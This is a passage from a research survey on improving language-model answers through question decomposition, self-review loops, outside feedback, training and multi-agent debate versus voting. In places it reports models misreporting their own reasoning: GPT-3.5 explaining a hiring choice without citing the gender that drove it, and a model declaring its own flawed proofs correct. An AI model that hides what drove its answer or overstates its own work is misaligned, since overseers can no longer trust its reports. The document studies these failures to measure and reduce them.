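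Answers can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. When GPT-5.1 was asked for the area of the most populous city in Punjab, it answered 159 square kilometers directly and 1,772 through sub-questions, which had led it to Lahore. The dataset's answer is 310. India and Pakistan each have a Punjab, and the question doesn't specify which. Abstaining is reasonable here, though asking the user would be better.

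### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

Someone reading the sub-answers needs to know whether the model used them. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the experimenters swapped the applicants' genders and kept their other traits, it switched to the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender.

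Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, break faithfulness into three requirements. Let P be the prompt, C the written reasoning and A the answer. The reasoning must be sufficient, complete and necessary:

$$H(A \mid C) \text{ is low}, \qquad I(P;A \mid C) \approx 0, \qquad \text{changing } C \text{ changes } A.$$

The first condition means that the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer. The second means that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer beyond what the reasoning gives, so no unmentioned detail can have influenced it. The nursing explanations fail this condition. The third rules out reasoning that the model writes but then ignores, and testing it requires editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

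### Separate contexts: the 2023 experiment

The idea that sub-questions could make reasoning more faithful goes back to Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues' *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model.

The paper compares an ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In the first, the model writes and answers its sub-questions in a single context that also contains the original question. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it asks when each band formed, answers 1996 and 2004, and picks "yes".

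The second kind, factored decomposition, uses separate contexts. The model first writes a list of sub-questions, some of which may refer to the answers of others. It answers each sub-question that doesn't depend on a missing answer, using a fresh context that leaves out the original question. It then fills those answers into the remaining sub-questions and repeats until it has what it needs. In a final call, it sees the original question with all the sub-questions and answers. A user's hint about the answer in the original question can't directly affect the sub-answers, although the model sees it when it writes the sub-questions.

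The researchers tested whether the model relied on its reasoning by altering that reasoning. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each step and checked whether the model already gave its final answer. In another, they had the model insert a mistake into one step, rewrite everything after it, and answer again. They also tested for hidden influences by adding a user remark suggesting a wrong answer.

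| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

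Of the three methods, factored decomposition gave the most faithful reasoning on all three tests but had the lowest accuracy. It was still more accurate than answering immediately after seeing worked examples, which scored 79.7%.

The results are mixed when the model answers the sub-questions in a single context. Inserted mistakes changed the answer three times as often as with a chain of thought, but the model also adopted the user's suggested answer more often. Putting reasoning into question form therefore does not protect against a hint that remains in the context. In another test, every worked example had "A" as its correct answer, which had little effect on any of the three methods.

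The mistake test can't distinguish a model that notices an inserted error and recovers from it from a model that never used the step, because both keep their original answer. The test counts both as unfaithful, although users would want a model to recover from the error. The result for suggested answers is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, since the model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning.

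### Does the trade-off persist?

Newer models still seem to lose accuracy when they answer sub-questions in separate contexts. Madhwal and colleagues tested two regimes, Assistive and Incremental, which differ in much the same way as the two kinds of decomposition from 2023. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 scored 54.3% with all the sub-questions in one context and 46.1% with separate calls. On FRAMES, its score fell from 72.1% to 65.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by about seven points on both datasets. On Bamboogle, neither model lost a full point.

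The gain in faithfulness is less clear. Luo and colleagues tested their own version of factored decomposition with two Qwen3.5 models and a Gemma 4 model on 100 questions designed to elicit social bias. They changed one detail of a question at a time, measured how much the answer shifted, and compared that with how often the explanation cited the detail. The correlation rose for all three models, from 0.78 to 0.83, from 0.73 to 0.78 and from 0.62 to 0.72, but the uncertainty intervals overlap widely. A second measure, how well the explanation helps another model predict the answer to an altered question, improved slightly for the Qwen models and worsened for Gemma.

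Factored decomposition also failed to reduce the number of hidden influences in the larger Qwen model. Luo and colleagues point out that the model still has the full question when it chooses its sub-questions. One test question describes two women on a conference panel, one who uses a wheelchair and is taking notes and one who is confidently answering questions. The model must say who knew the material, but the description doesn't give enough information to tell. A model influenced by the wheelchair could generate only a sub-question about who was answering confidently, get a true answer, and produce a list of sub-questions that never mentions disability.

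Their own remedy is to delete every detail the explanation doesn't cite and ask the question again. This cut the hidden influences in the same model from 12 to 6. Combining it with factored decomposition raised the correlation to between 0.80 and 0.89 for the three models.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, measured both accuracy and reliance on reasoning, though with everything in one context. They removed one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and counted how often the answer changed. A prompt telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to break film reviews down one indicator at a time raised that rate from 11.9% to 20.6%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. This looks like the old trade-off between accuracy and reliance on reasoning, but it comes from one model and one simple task. The measure also misses redundant reasoning. If the model's reasoning cites two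 damning phrases from a review in separate sentences, removing either sentence may not change the answer, even though the model used both.

Training may work better than prompting. Jia and colleagues tried blocking the connection from the prompt to the answer during training updates, so that the model learns to pass information through its written reasoning. This applies the principle behind factored decomposition inside the model, without users having to pay for extra calls.

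### What a person gains from the list

A visible list of sub-questions and their answers lets a person check an answer in pieces. For example, anyone can look up when The Shins formed, and a wrong date shows where the reasoning failed. With factored decomposition, the reader also knows that the model answered each sub-question without seeing the user's opinion. But making answers easier to check may not make people check them better.

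Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some of the texts. When the reasoning was broken into sub-problems, participants reported errors in 20.8% of the correct texts, compared with 7.7% for a plain chain of thought. They located the planted errors 90.5% of the time with sub-problems and 95.5% with the chain. Each participant judged only one text per format for errors, so these differences reflect only a few people's answers. More participants said errors were easiest to locate with sub-problems (13) than with the chain (10), but the study gives no evidence that sub-problems made checking more accurate.

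A larger experiment found that showing people a list of sub-claims can make them less critical. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked ten factual claims with help from an AI system that was wrong about three of them. On those three claims, people who saw only the system's overall verdict were right 34% of the time. Those who also saw its sub-claims and its verdict on each were right 24% of the time. A third group, who had to judge each sub-claim themselves from the supporting documents, were right 34% of the time.

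Over all ten claims, the group without a list got 71% right, compared with 67% for those who saw the steps and 66% for those who worked through them. A fourth group, which also had to rate how useful each document was, got 62% right and reported the highest mental load. Among those who worked through the steps, with or without the ratings, the half who judged the sub-claims more accurately got 70% of the full claims right, compared with 58% for the other half.

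## Asking a model to review its own answer, round after round

In self-review, the model usually answers the question, writes a critique of its answer, and then answers again with the critique in its context. This first round takes three calls to the model, and each further round adds two, one for a new critique and one for a new answer.

### The 2023 experiments

Jie Huang and colleagues ran this loop in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find problems with their previous answers. In one word problem, Christina is buying $2 gift bags for a party. She invites 16 friends but needs only 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18. After the critique, it corrected this to $24. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day for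 30 days, and yogurts are four for $5. The model correctly answered $75, but changed its answer to $37.50 after the same prompt.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered every question in both sets, and GPT-4 answered a sample of 200 from each.

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Loop stops once the answer is right |
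|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

The last column shows why earlier studies reported gains from the same loop. In those studies, the loop ended as soon as an answer matched the correct one, so the model never reviewed a right answer. On CommonSenseQA, this stopping rule accounts for almost all of the gain. Each question has five options, so a program that replaced a wrong answer with a random untried option, up to twice, would fix half the errors and raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% without reading the question.

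Without the correct answers, the model has to decide for itself whether to keep its draft, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it judges its own reasoning too poorly to do this well. The collapse on CommonSenseQA is also partly due to the prompt, which presupposes that the answer has problems. Several wrong options usually look relevant, so the model can easily find a reason to switch. With a more neutral prompt to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K went from 91.5% to 91.0% after two rounds, a difference of one question in a sample of 200.

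A different flaw inflated one of the results for Self-Refine. The task was to write text containing all of 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't make clear that every word was required, and only the critique prompt had the model identify missing words. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the words in its first draft, more than the 67.0% originally reported after review. Reviewing these drafts lowered the figure to 75.1%.

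Accuracy before and after review gives only the difference between the number of answers fixed and the number spoiled. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) worked out the possible values of both numbers for the GPT-4 result on GSM8K. Right answers fell from 191 to 183 in the first round, and only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so GPT-4 fixed between zero and nine and spoiled between 8 and 17. The loss is very unlikely to be chance if it spoiled eight and fixed none, but could easily be chance if it spoiled 17 and fixed nine.

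### Where repeated review leads

Two probabilities determine how a round of review changes accuracy. The confidence level (CL) is the probability that a correct answer stays correct, and the critique score (CS) is the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. CL does not measure the model's stated confidence. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used both probabilities to predict accuracy over many rounds.

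Let $Acc_t$ be the accuracy after round $t$. The right answers after a round consist of those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and became right:

$$Acc_t = CL \cdot Acc_{t-1} + CS \cdot (1 - Acc_{t-1}).$$

Accuracy stops changing when the answers spoiled in a round balance the answers fixed. Setting $Acc_t = Acc_{t-1} = L$ and solving gives the limit

$$L = \frac{CS}{1 - CL + CS}.$$

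Subtracting $L$ from both sides of the first equation shows how the distance to the limit changes:

$$Acc_t - L = (CL - CS)(Acc_{t-1} - L), \qquad \text{so} \qquad Acc_t = L + (CL - CS)^t (Acc_0 - L).$$

In practice a model is more likely to end up right if it starts from a right answer, so CL − CS lies between 0 and 1. Each round multiplies the distance between the model's accuracy and the limit by CL − CS, so a smaller value means faster convergence. The starting accuracy doesn't affect the limit, but review raises accuracy only if the model starts below it.

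For example, suppose CL is 0.95 and CS is 0.20. The limit is then 0.20 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 80%. At that accuracy, a round of review on 100 questions changes four of the 80 right answers to wrong and four of the 20 wrong answers to right, so the total stays the same. Since CL − CS is 0.75, each round moves accuracy a quarter of the remaining way to the limit. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65%, 68.8% and 71.6% over three rounds. A model with the same CL and CS that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% after one round and 85.6% after two.

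The same condition can be written as a comparison of odds. Review improves accuracy when

$$\frac{CS}{1 - CL} > \frac{Acc}{1 - Acc}.$$

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, arrive at the same threshold and recommend another round only while it is met. The threshold rises quickly with accuracy. As Reitich points out, it is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a review that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. GPT-4 started at about 95% on GSM8K, so it had few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil.

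### How far to trust the formula

Yang and colleagues estimated CL and CS from a single round and compared the predicted accuracy curve with measured accuracy over five rounds. They tested only some of the 64 combinations of eight models and eight datasets. In the published plots, the measured accuracies appear close to the predicted curves and approach the limit without passing it, but the paper gives no numerical error for the fit.

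They also artificially set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, and the accuracy always converged to the same value. When they changed the prompt to "Are you sure?", its accuracy on GSM8K fell toward a limit below its starting point. So the limit depends on the model, the task and the prompt, and one could choose a prompt by measuring which gives the highest limit.

The formula assumes that the model sees only its last answer and that CL and CS stay constant from round to round. The first assumption held in these experiments but doesn't hold in an ordinary chat, where the earlier drafts and critiques stay in the context. CL and CS were nearly constant for Llama 3 8B, but there is a general reason to expect CS to fall. Suppose that half of a model's wrong answers are slips, which it fixes 40% of the time, and half come from facts it doesn't know, which it never fixes.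 CS is then 20% in the first round. By the second round, the model has fixed some of the slips, so they make up a smaller share of the original errors that remain, and CS for those errors drops to 15%.

DeepSeek-R1 is a clear exception to constant rates. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports its results turn by turn on a set of difficult problems. Calculations from those results show that CL fell from 94% in the first round of review to 57% in the second, while CS rose from 3% to 14%. A forecast based on the first round alone would have been badly wrong. Yang and colleagues tested no models newer than the GPT-4 Turbo generation, so the good fit they found may not carry over to models that reason at length before answering.

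Other studies have found that repeated review can lower or raise accuracy. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models failed to recognize their correct answers and, over several iterations, spoiled more answers than they fixed. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), performance on six tasks rose and then leveled off, usually after one round for multiple-choice questions. The recursion is consistent with both results because accuracy can either fall or rise toward its limit.

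### Self-review in newer models

Newer models still lose accuracy on some tasks when they review their own answers, but they gain on others, sometimes a lot. Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*. One round of review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (questions about inferring causes from correlations).

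The first answer needs as much attention as the review, as the largest gain on GSM8K shows. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0% when the review fixed 381 answers and made 44 correct ones wrong. But this model normally scores far above 17.4% on GSM8K with a chain of thought. The first prompt was probably much weaker than it could have been, as in the Self-Refine example, and a better one might have made the review unnecessary.

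Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks on which they expected review to work. The clearest example was satisfiability, in which the model sets a list of variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. A solution can be very hard to find but takes only one pass through the formula to check. Review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%, and neither model changed a right answer to a wrong one. Across five models, review removed about two-thirds of the errors.

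The results were weaker on harder questions. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, only two of the five models showed a statistically significant improvement. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy it was to check answers to each type of BBEH task. Review tended to help more on tasks with easier-to-check answers (rank correlation of 0.65).

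Both studies give enough detail to calculate CL, CS and the limit they imply. The figures for BoolQ and GSM8K come from Zhang, and the others from Stav and colleagues.

| Model and task | CL | CS | Implied limit | First answer | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 100% | 73.7% | 100% | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 62.1% | 19.6% | 34.1% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
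| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 96.5% | 25.0% | 87.8% | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 98.6% | 20.7% | 93.6% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 94.6% | 35.0% | 86.5% | 89.3% | 88.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 97.5% | 27.3% | 91.5% | 92.5% | 92.2% |

Accuracy falls in exactly the cases where it starts above the limit, but this follows from arithmetic and doesn't test the theory. The figures cover only one round, so whether further rounds would approach these limits is an open question. The table is more useful for comparing models. On BoolQ, Llama fixed a larger share of its errors than OLMo did, but it lost accuracy because it changed right answers to wrong ones almost four times as often. Claude Haiku's CL was 100% on satisfiability but 62.1% on BBEH, so how well a model keeps its right answers depends heavily on the task.

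The wording of the prompt also affects that ability. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers on BoolQ with five different review prompts. All five prompts lowered average accuracy, the neutral one the least. The prompts that pushed harder for a change spoiled more additional answers than they fixed.

Self-review improves open-ended work little, even though such work leaves more room for improvement. *RefineBench* contains 1,000 problems in areas such as law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten criteria, and a response passes only if it meets them all. Over five turns, self-review changed the pass rates of 34 models by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 29.5% to 31.3%. In law, however, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points.

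People improve when given a second look. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave crowdworkers and five models the same two-pass task. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the average person's score rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while no model's score changed by more than about 1.5 points. On film reviews rated from 1 to 10, people's squared error fell by 18%, while every model's rose, by 5% to 29%. However, people had more room to improve on the ratings because their first attempts were worse than the models'. The prompt also presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked for agreement or disagreement. With a more neutral prompt, the models' ratings still got worse, but by less.

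The models had some ability to spot their errors. On the mathematics questions, they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. But they often replaced one wrong answer with another, and they had more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Passes after the first revision, up to five, added almost nothing. Tests with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 confirmed the general pattern.

Tao and colleagues argue that review without outside information can't reduce uncertainty about the answer. Like Tran and Kiela's argument about messages between copies, this holds only for a model that makes perfect use of its context. In the satisfiability problems, the formula in the prompt determines which assignments are correct, yet a second pass helped. A longer first answer might have helped as much, but neither Zhang nor Stav and colleagues compared review with a longer chain of thought or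 a vote with the same compute budget. In Mirzaei's matched tests on mathematics, no method of this kind reliably beat voting.

### What an outside signal changes

An outside signal can prevent the model from changing a right answer. If a program passes a complete set of tests, the loop ends and the program stays as it is, so CL is 1. The limit then becomes 100%, and the recursion simplifies to

$$Acc_t = 1 - (1 - CS)^t (1 - Acc_0).$$

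With the same CS of 0.20 as before, a model that starts at 60% now reaches 68%, 74.4% and 79.5% after one, two and three rounds. A model that starts at 90% rises to 92% after one round instead of falling to 87.5%. Yang and colleagues simulated this case by stopping the loop at the first right answer, and the measured curves again matched the predicted ones.

The signal can also identify the error. A failed test may show the input, the expected output and what the program returned. For the question about the telephone's inventor, a search would correct a draft that put Bell's death in 1923. A bare verdict of "wrong" wouldn't supply the right date, so a CS estimated from easily fixed mistakes would overstate how much repeated attempts could improve accuracy.

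Tao and colleagues separated these effects by telling each model only whether its answer was right. This raised all five models' accuracy on the mathematics questions by 1.1 to 7.4 points over unaided review. The models kept at least 97% of their right answers. But DeepSeek-R1 fixed only 41% of the answers it was told were wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, GPT-4o 33%, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B about 17% each. Picking at random among the three remaining options would fix 33%. For the weaker models, much of the improvement therefore came from leaving right answers unchanged.

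More specific feedback helps far more. When Lee and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.1 which criteria its response had failed, its pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4% in five turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when given the whole checklist without being told which items it had failed, compared with 31.3% when it reviewed its work unaided. This suggests that the model can often make the necessary changes but can't identify them on its own. The comparison favors feedback, though, because the checklist also reveals the grading criteria. A fair baseline would include those criteria in the first prompt, as Huang and colleagues argued about the missing words.

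Models can fail to correct their answers even when told exactly what is wrong. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, asked 19 models to write texts that met exact requirements, such as a set number of words. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, including how many words to add or remove. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, met them in only 17.4%.

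Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8% of cases and the much larger Qwen3 32B in 56.0%. Starting from identical drafts on the word-count task, Llama beat three other open models by 42 to 77 points, so its advantage came from revising. Failed attempts often repeated an earlier draft word for word. Deleting the earlier conversation changed how often models escaped this repetition but didn't reliably raise their final success. For the strongest models, acting on clear feedback about simple requirements is nearly a solved problem, but feedback that good is hard to get on other tasks.

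Unreliable outside text can make the result worse. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the model also received helper material written by a second model, it broke 100. Incomplete tests can also end the loop too early, because a wrong program that passes them all is not revised again.

### Training a model to correct itself

Most of the experiments above change only the prompt, but training can change CL and CS themselves. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks, but concluded that large-scale fine-tuning could make it work. Since then, researchers have mostly turned to reinforcement learning. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews several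 such methods, including SCoRe, which trains a model over multiple turns, and S²R, which trains checking and correcting as separate skills. It concludes that these methods work because they reward the outcome.

*MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to revise the code it writes to reproduce a chart from an image. In the first stage, the model writes one draft and many revisions of it, so training can reward the revisions that improve the draft. In the second stage, it writes a new draft for each revision, and training improves both. Because the model's first drafts also got better, comparing drafts with revisions after training would miss part of the benefit.

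Successful corrections can be too rare for a model to learn much from them. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) addresses this by sampling several answers to the same question and pairing a wrong answer with a right one, as if the right one were its revision. This provides many examples of successful correction for little extra compute, since training generates the answers anyway. The method also includes pairs of right answers, so the model learns to keep a good answer.

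Models can also learn to judge their own work more strictly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that its model could improve a mathematical proof when a separate verifier pointed out the faults, but tended to declare its own flawed proofs correct. A revised reward credited the model both for a good proof and for giving that proof the same score as the verifier did, so the model earned more reward by admitting a fault than by hiding it.

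Training a model to check its answers may reduce the need for a separate review. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small Qwen models learned only to verify their own solutions. On six mathematics benchmarks, they solved problems about as well as models trained directly to solve them, and sometimes better, with efficient reasoning traces. All these methods still depend on an outside signal, such as a correct answer or a verifier's score, but they use it during training so that the model can work without it later.

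## Debate between copies of one model, compared with voting

A model that has settled on an answer stops producing new ideas when it reflects on its own, even if the answer is wrong. Liang and colleagues proposed debate for this reason in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) calls this problem "degeneration-of-thought" and lists it among the limits of single models.

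A second copy of a model may start from a different answer and give the first something new to consider. Comparing debate with voting shows whether the copies become more accurate by reading one another's answers.

### The 2023 protocol

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the protocol that many later ones build on. Several copies of a model, called agents, first answer the question separately. A program then pastes the other agents' full responses into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. The agents update their answers in parallel, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds. By the end the agents almost always agree, and if they don't, a majority vote decides.

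In one example, two agents must find the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly calculates 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. The other sets up the wrong equation and answers 225. After reading the correct solution, it accepts the 140 rubies but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds, which gives 560. It reaches 595 only after a second exchange.

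Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three agents and two rounds, using GPT-3.5. The table includes MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and a test in which the model wrote short biographies of computer scientists.

| Task | Sample | One answer | Self-review | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K | 100 | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
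| MMLU | 100 | 63.9% | 57.7% | not tested | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 524 | 66.0% | 68.3% | not tested | 73.8% |

Debate had the highest score on every task. On 300 chess positions, the chess engine Stockfish also rated its moves as stronger than those chosen by a vote. But on GSM8K, debate beat the vote by only four questions out of 100, about the standard error of either score, and the vote used only three responses, fewer than the debate. Du and colleagues left voting out of the MMLU and biography tests, saying the responses were hard to compare. That is true of biographies, but MMLU is multiple choice, so a vote would have been easy to run.

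The paper also describes debates in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one. In one problem, a 200-gigabyte download runs at 2 gigabytes a minute and stops 40% of the way through. A restart takes 20 minutes, and the download starts over from zero. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's response, ChatGPT gave the correct answer, 160. Voting between the first two answers could not have produced it. But the paper doesn't report how often this happens, and a second attempt by ChatGPT alone might also have found the mistake.

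Accuracy on arithmetic rose with more agents and with more rounds, up to about four rounds. Prompts that made agents hold on to their answers slowed agreement but led to better final answers. Agents rarely changed their answers about facts that many copies had given independently, so debate mainly affected answers the model was unsure about. Sometimes all the agents agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

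### A vote with as many answers

Huang and colleagues reran the GSM8K test in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They kept the prompts, the version of GPT-3.5, the three agents and the two rounds, but used all 1,319 test questions instead of 100. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Responses per question | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no exchange yet | 82.5% |
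| 6 | 83.2% after one round | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% after two rounds | 88.2% |

With nine responses each, the vote got about 69 more questions right than the debate. The second round of debate added three responses but left accuracy almost unchanged, whereas adding three responses to the vote raised its accuracy by 2.9 points. Du and colleagues label the first answers "round 1" in their example, so their two rounds may have taken six responses, not nine, but the vote was more accurate than the debate with either number.

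Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is better described as a way to reach consistency than as critique. Both debate and voting favor the answer on which several attempts agree. Voting identifies that answer by counting, while debate relies on the model to select an answer.

### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether this result extends beyond one set of word problems. They ran debates among five copies of Qwen2.5 7B and among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on seven benchmarks, each with 100 to 300 questions. The benchmarks covered arithmetic, grade-school math word problems (GSM8K), medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, everyday knowledge, and predicting which of two responses people preferred. The table shows average accuracy across all seven.

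| Method | Responses per question | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 20 | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting did better than debate while using a third as many responses as the shortest debate. Longer debates did worse than shorter ones, and with Qwen they did worse than a single agent.

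Arithmetic accounts for the whole gap between Qwen's average scores with voting and with debate. On that benchmark, Qwen scored 99% by voting and 76% after two rounds of debate. On the other six, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%, though debate still used three times as many responses. Llama did better with voting even without arithmetic, averaging 69.7% compared with 67.2% for debate.

Changing which agents read each other's responses didn't improve debate. When each agent read responses from only some of the others, the averages were similar. When a central agent merged the responses, Qwen's average fell to 65.5% after two rounds.

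The gap between debate and voting was smaller for stronger models. Five copies of Qwen2.5 32B scored 94.3% on GSM8K by voting and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. With three copies of GPT-4 on four benchmarks, debate scored between 1.5 points below voting and 0.7 points above it. None of these were reasoning models.

Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the final answer from each response. Choi and colleagues told their agents to put the final answer in curly brackets, and on GSM8K Qwen's vote beat its two-round debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. With the extraction method from the 2023 study, the debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. A program that can't find a correct answer marks it wrong, and these failures evidently lowered the vote's score more. Some of the early gains from debate may therefore have come from tidier formatting. This doesn't explain every difference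 between studies, because Huang and colleagues used the original prompts and voting still won.

### Why an exchange may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which agents learn from one another by counting. Each agent gives every possible answer a positive weight. Let $\alpha_1$ be the weight on the right answer and $S$ the sum of all the weights. Averaged over its random sampling, the agent answers correctly with probability

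$$p = \frac{\alpha_1}{S}.$$

In each round the agent reads $n$ answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time that answer appears. If the agents it reads are right as often as it is, it can expect $n\,p_{t-1}$ of those answers to be right. Since $\alpha_1 = S\,p_{t-1}$, its expected chance of being right after the round is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = \frac{\alpha_1 + n\,p_{t-1}}{S + n} = \frac{S\,p_{t-1} + n\,p_{t-1}}{S + n} = p_{t-1}.$$

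Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the current one, whatever has happened so far. A gambler's money over a series of fair bets is an example.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and an agent gives the right one a weight of 3 and the wrong one a weight of 2, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. If it reads five answers from agents of equal ability, on average three will be right and two wrong. Adding these to its weights gives 6 and 4, so its chance of being right is still 60%. In a particular round, four right answers would raise the chance to 70% and two would lower it to 50%, but over many debates the gains and losses cancel out.

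The result holds for identical agents that all read one another's answers. It can fail when each agent reads answers from only some of the others, because luck in the first round then leaves the agents with different beliefs.

The theorem concerns one agent's chance of being right, not the accuracy of the final vote. In the example, a vote among five agents is right 68.3% of the time before any exchange. After one round, all five have read the same answers and hold the same new weights, so an unlucky first round makes all of them more likely to be wrong. Averaged over the possible first rounds, a vote among their new answers is right 66.7% of the time. The debate has used ten responses by then, and a vote among nine independent responses would have been right 73.3% of the time.

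Choi and colleagues also prove a minimum accuracy for voting, but it is too low to be useful for groups this small. For five agents that are each right 60% of the time, it guarantees only about 10%. The evidence for voting with five agents therefore comes from the experiments and from direct calculations like the one above.

### Whether real debates are neutral

Neutrality in this sense means that a round of debate corrects as many answers as it spoils. The theorem also covers an agent that reads only its own previous answer, which amounts to self-review. But self-review often raises or lowers accuracy, sometimes by a lot, so real models don't always update by counting, as the theorem assumes they do.

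Choi and colleagues' measurements give the theorem mixed support. In one test on formal logic, they repeated each new round five times and compared its average accuracy with that of the previous round. The difference was never more than 2.3 points, as the theorem predicts. But over a longer debate on the same benchmark, the Qwen agents' average accuracy fell from 49.4% after round one to 40.5% after round five.

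The drop is much larger on arithmetic, where a single Qwen agent scored 81.4% and the debating agents averaged 54.0% after the first exchange (round one in the paper's notation). The paper doesn't explain the difference. Formatting failures or the limit of 512 tokens per response may account for part of it. Agents also adopt wrong answers from one another, which would make an exchange harmful rather than neutral.

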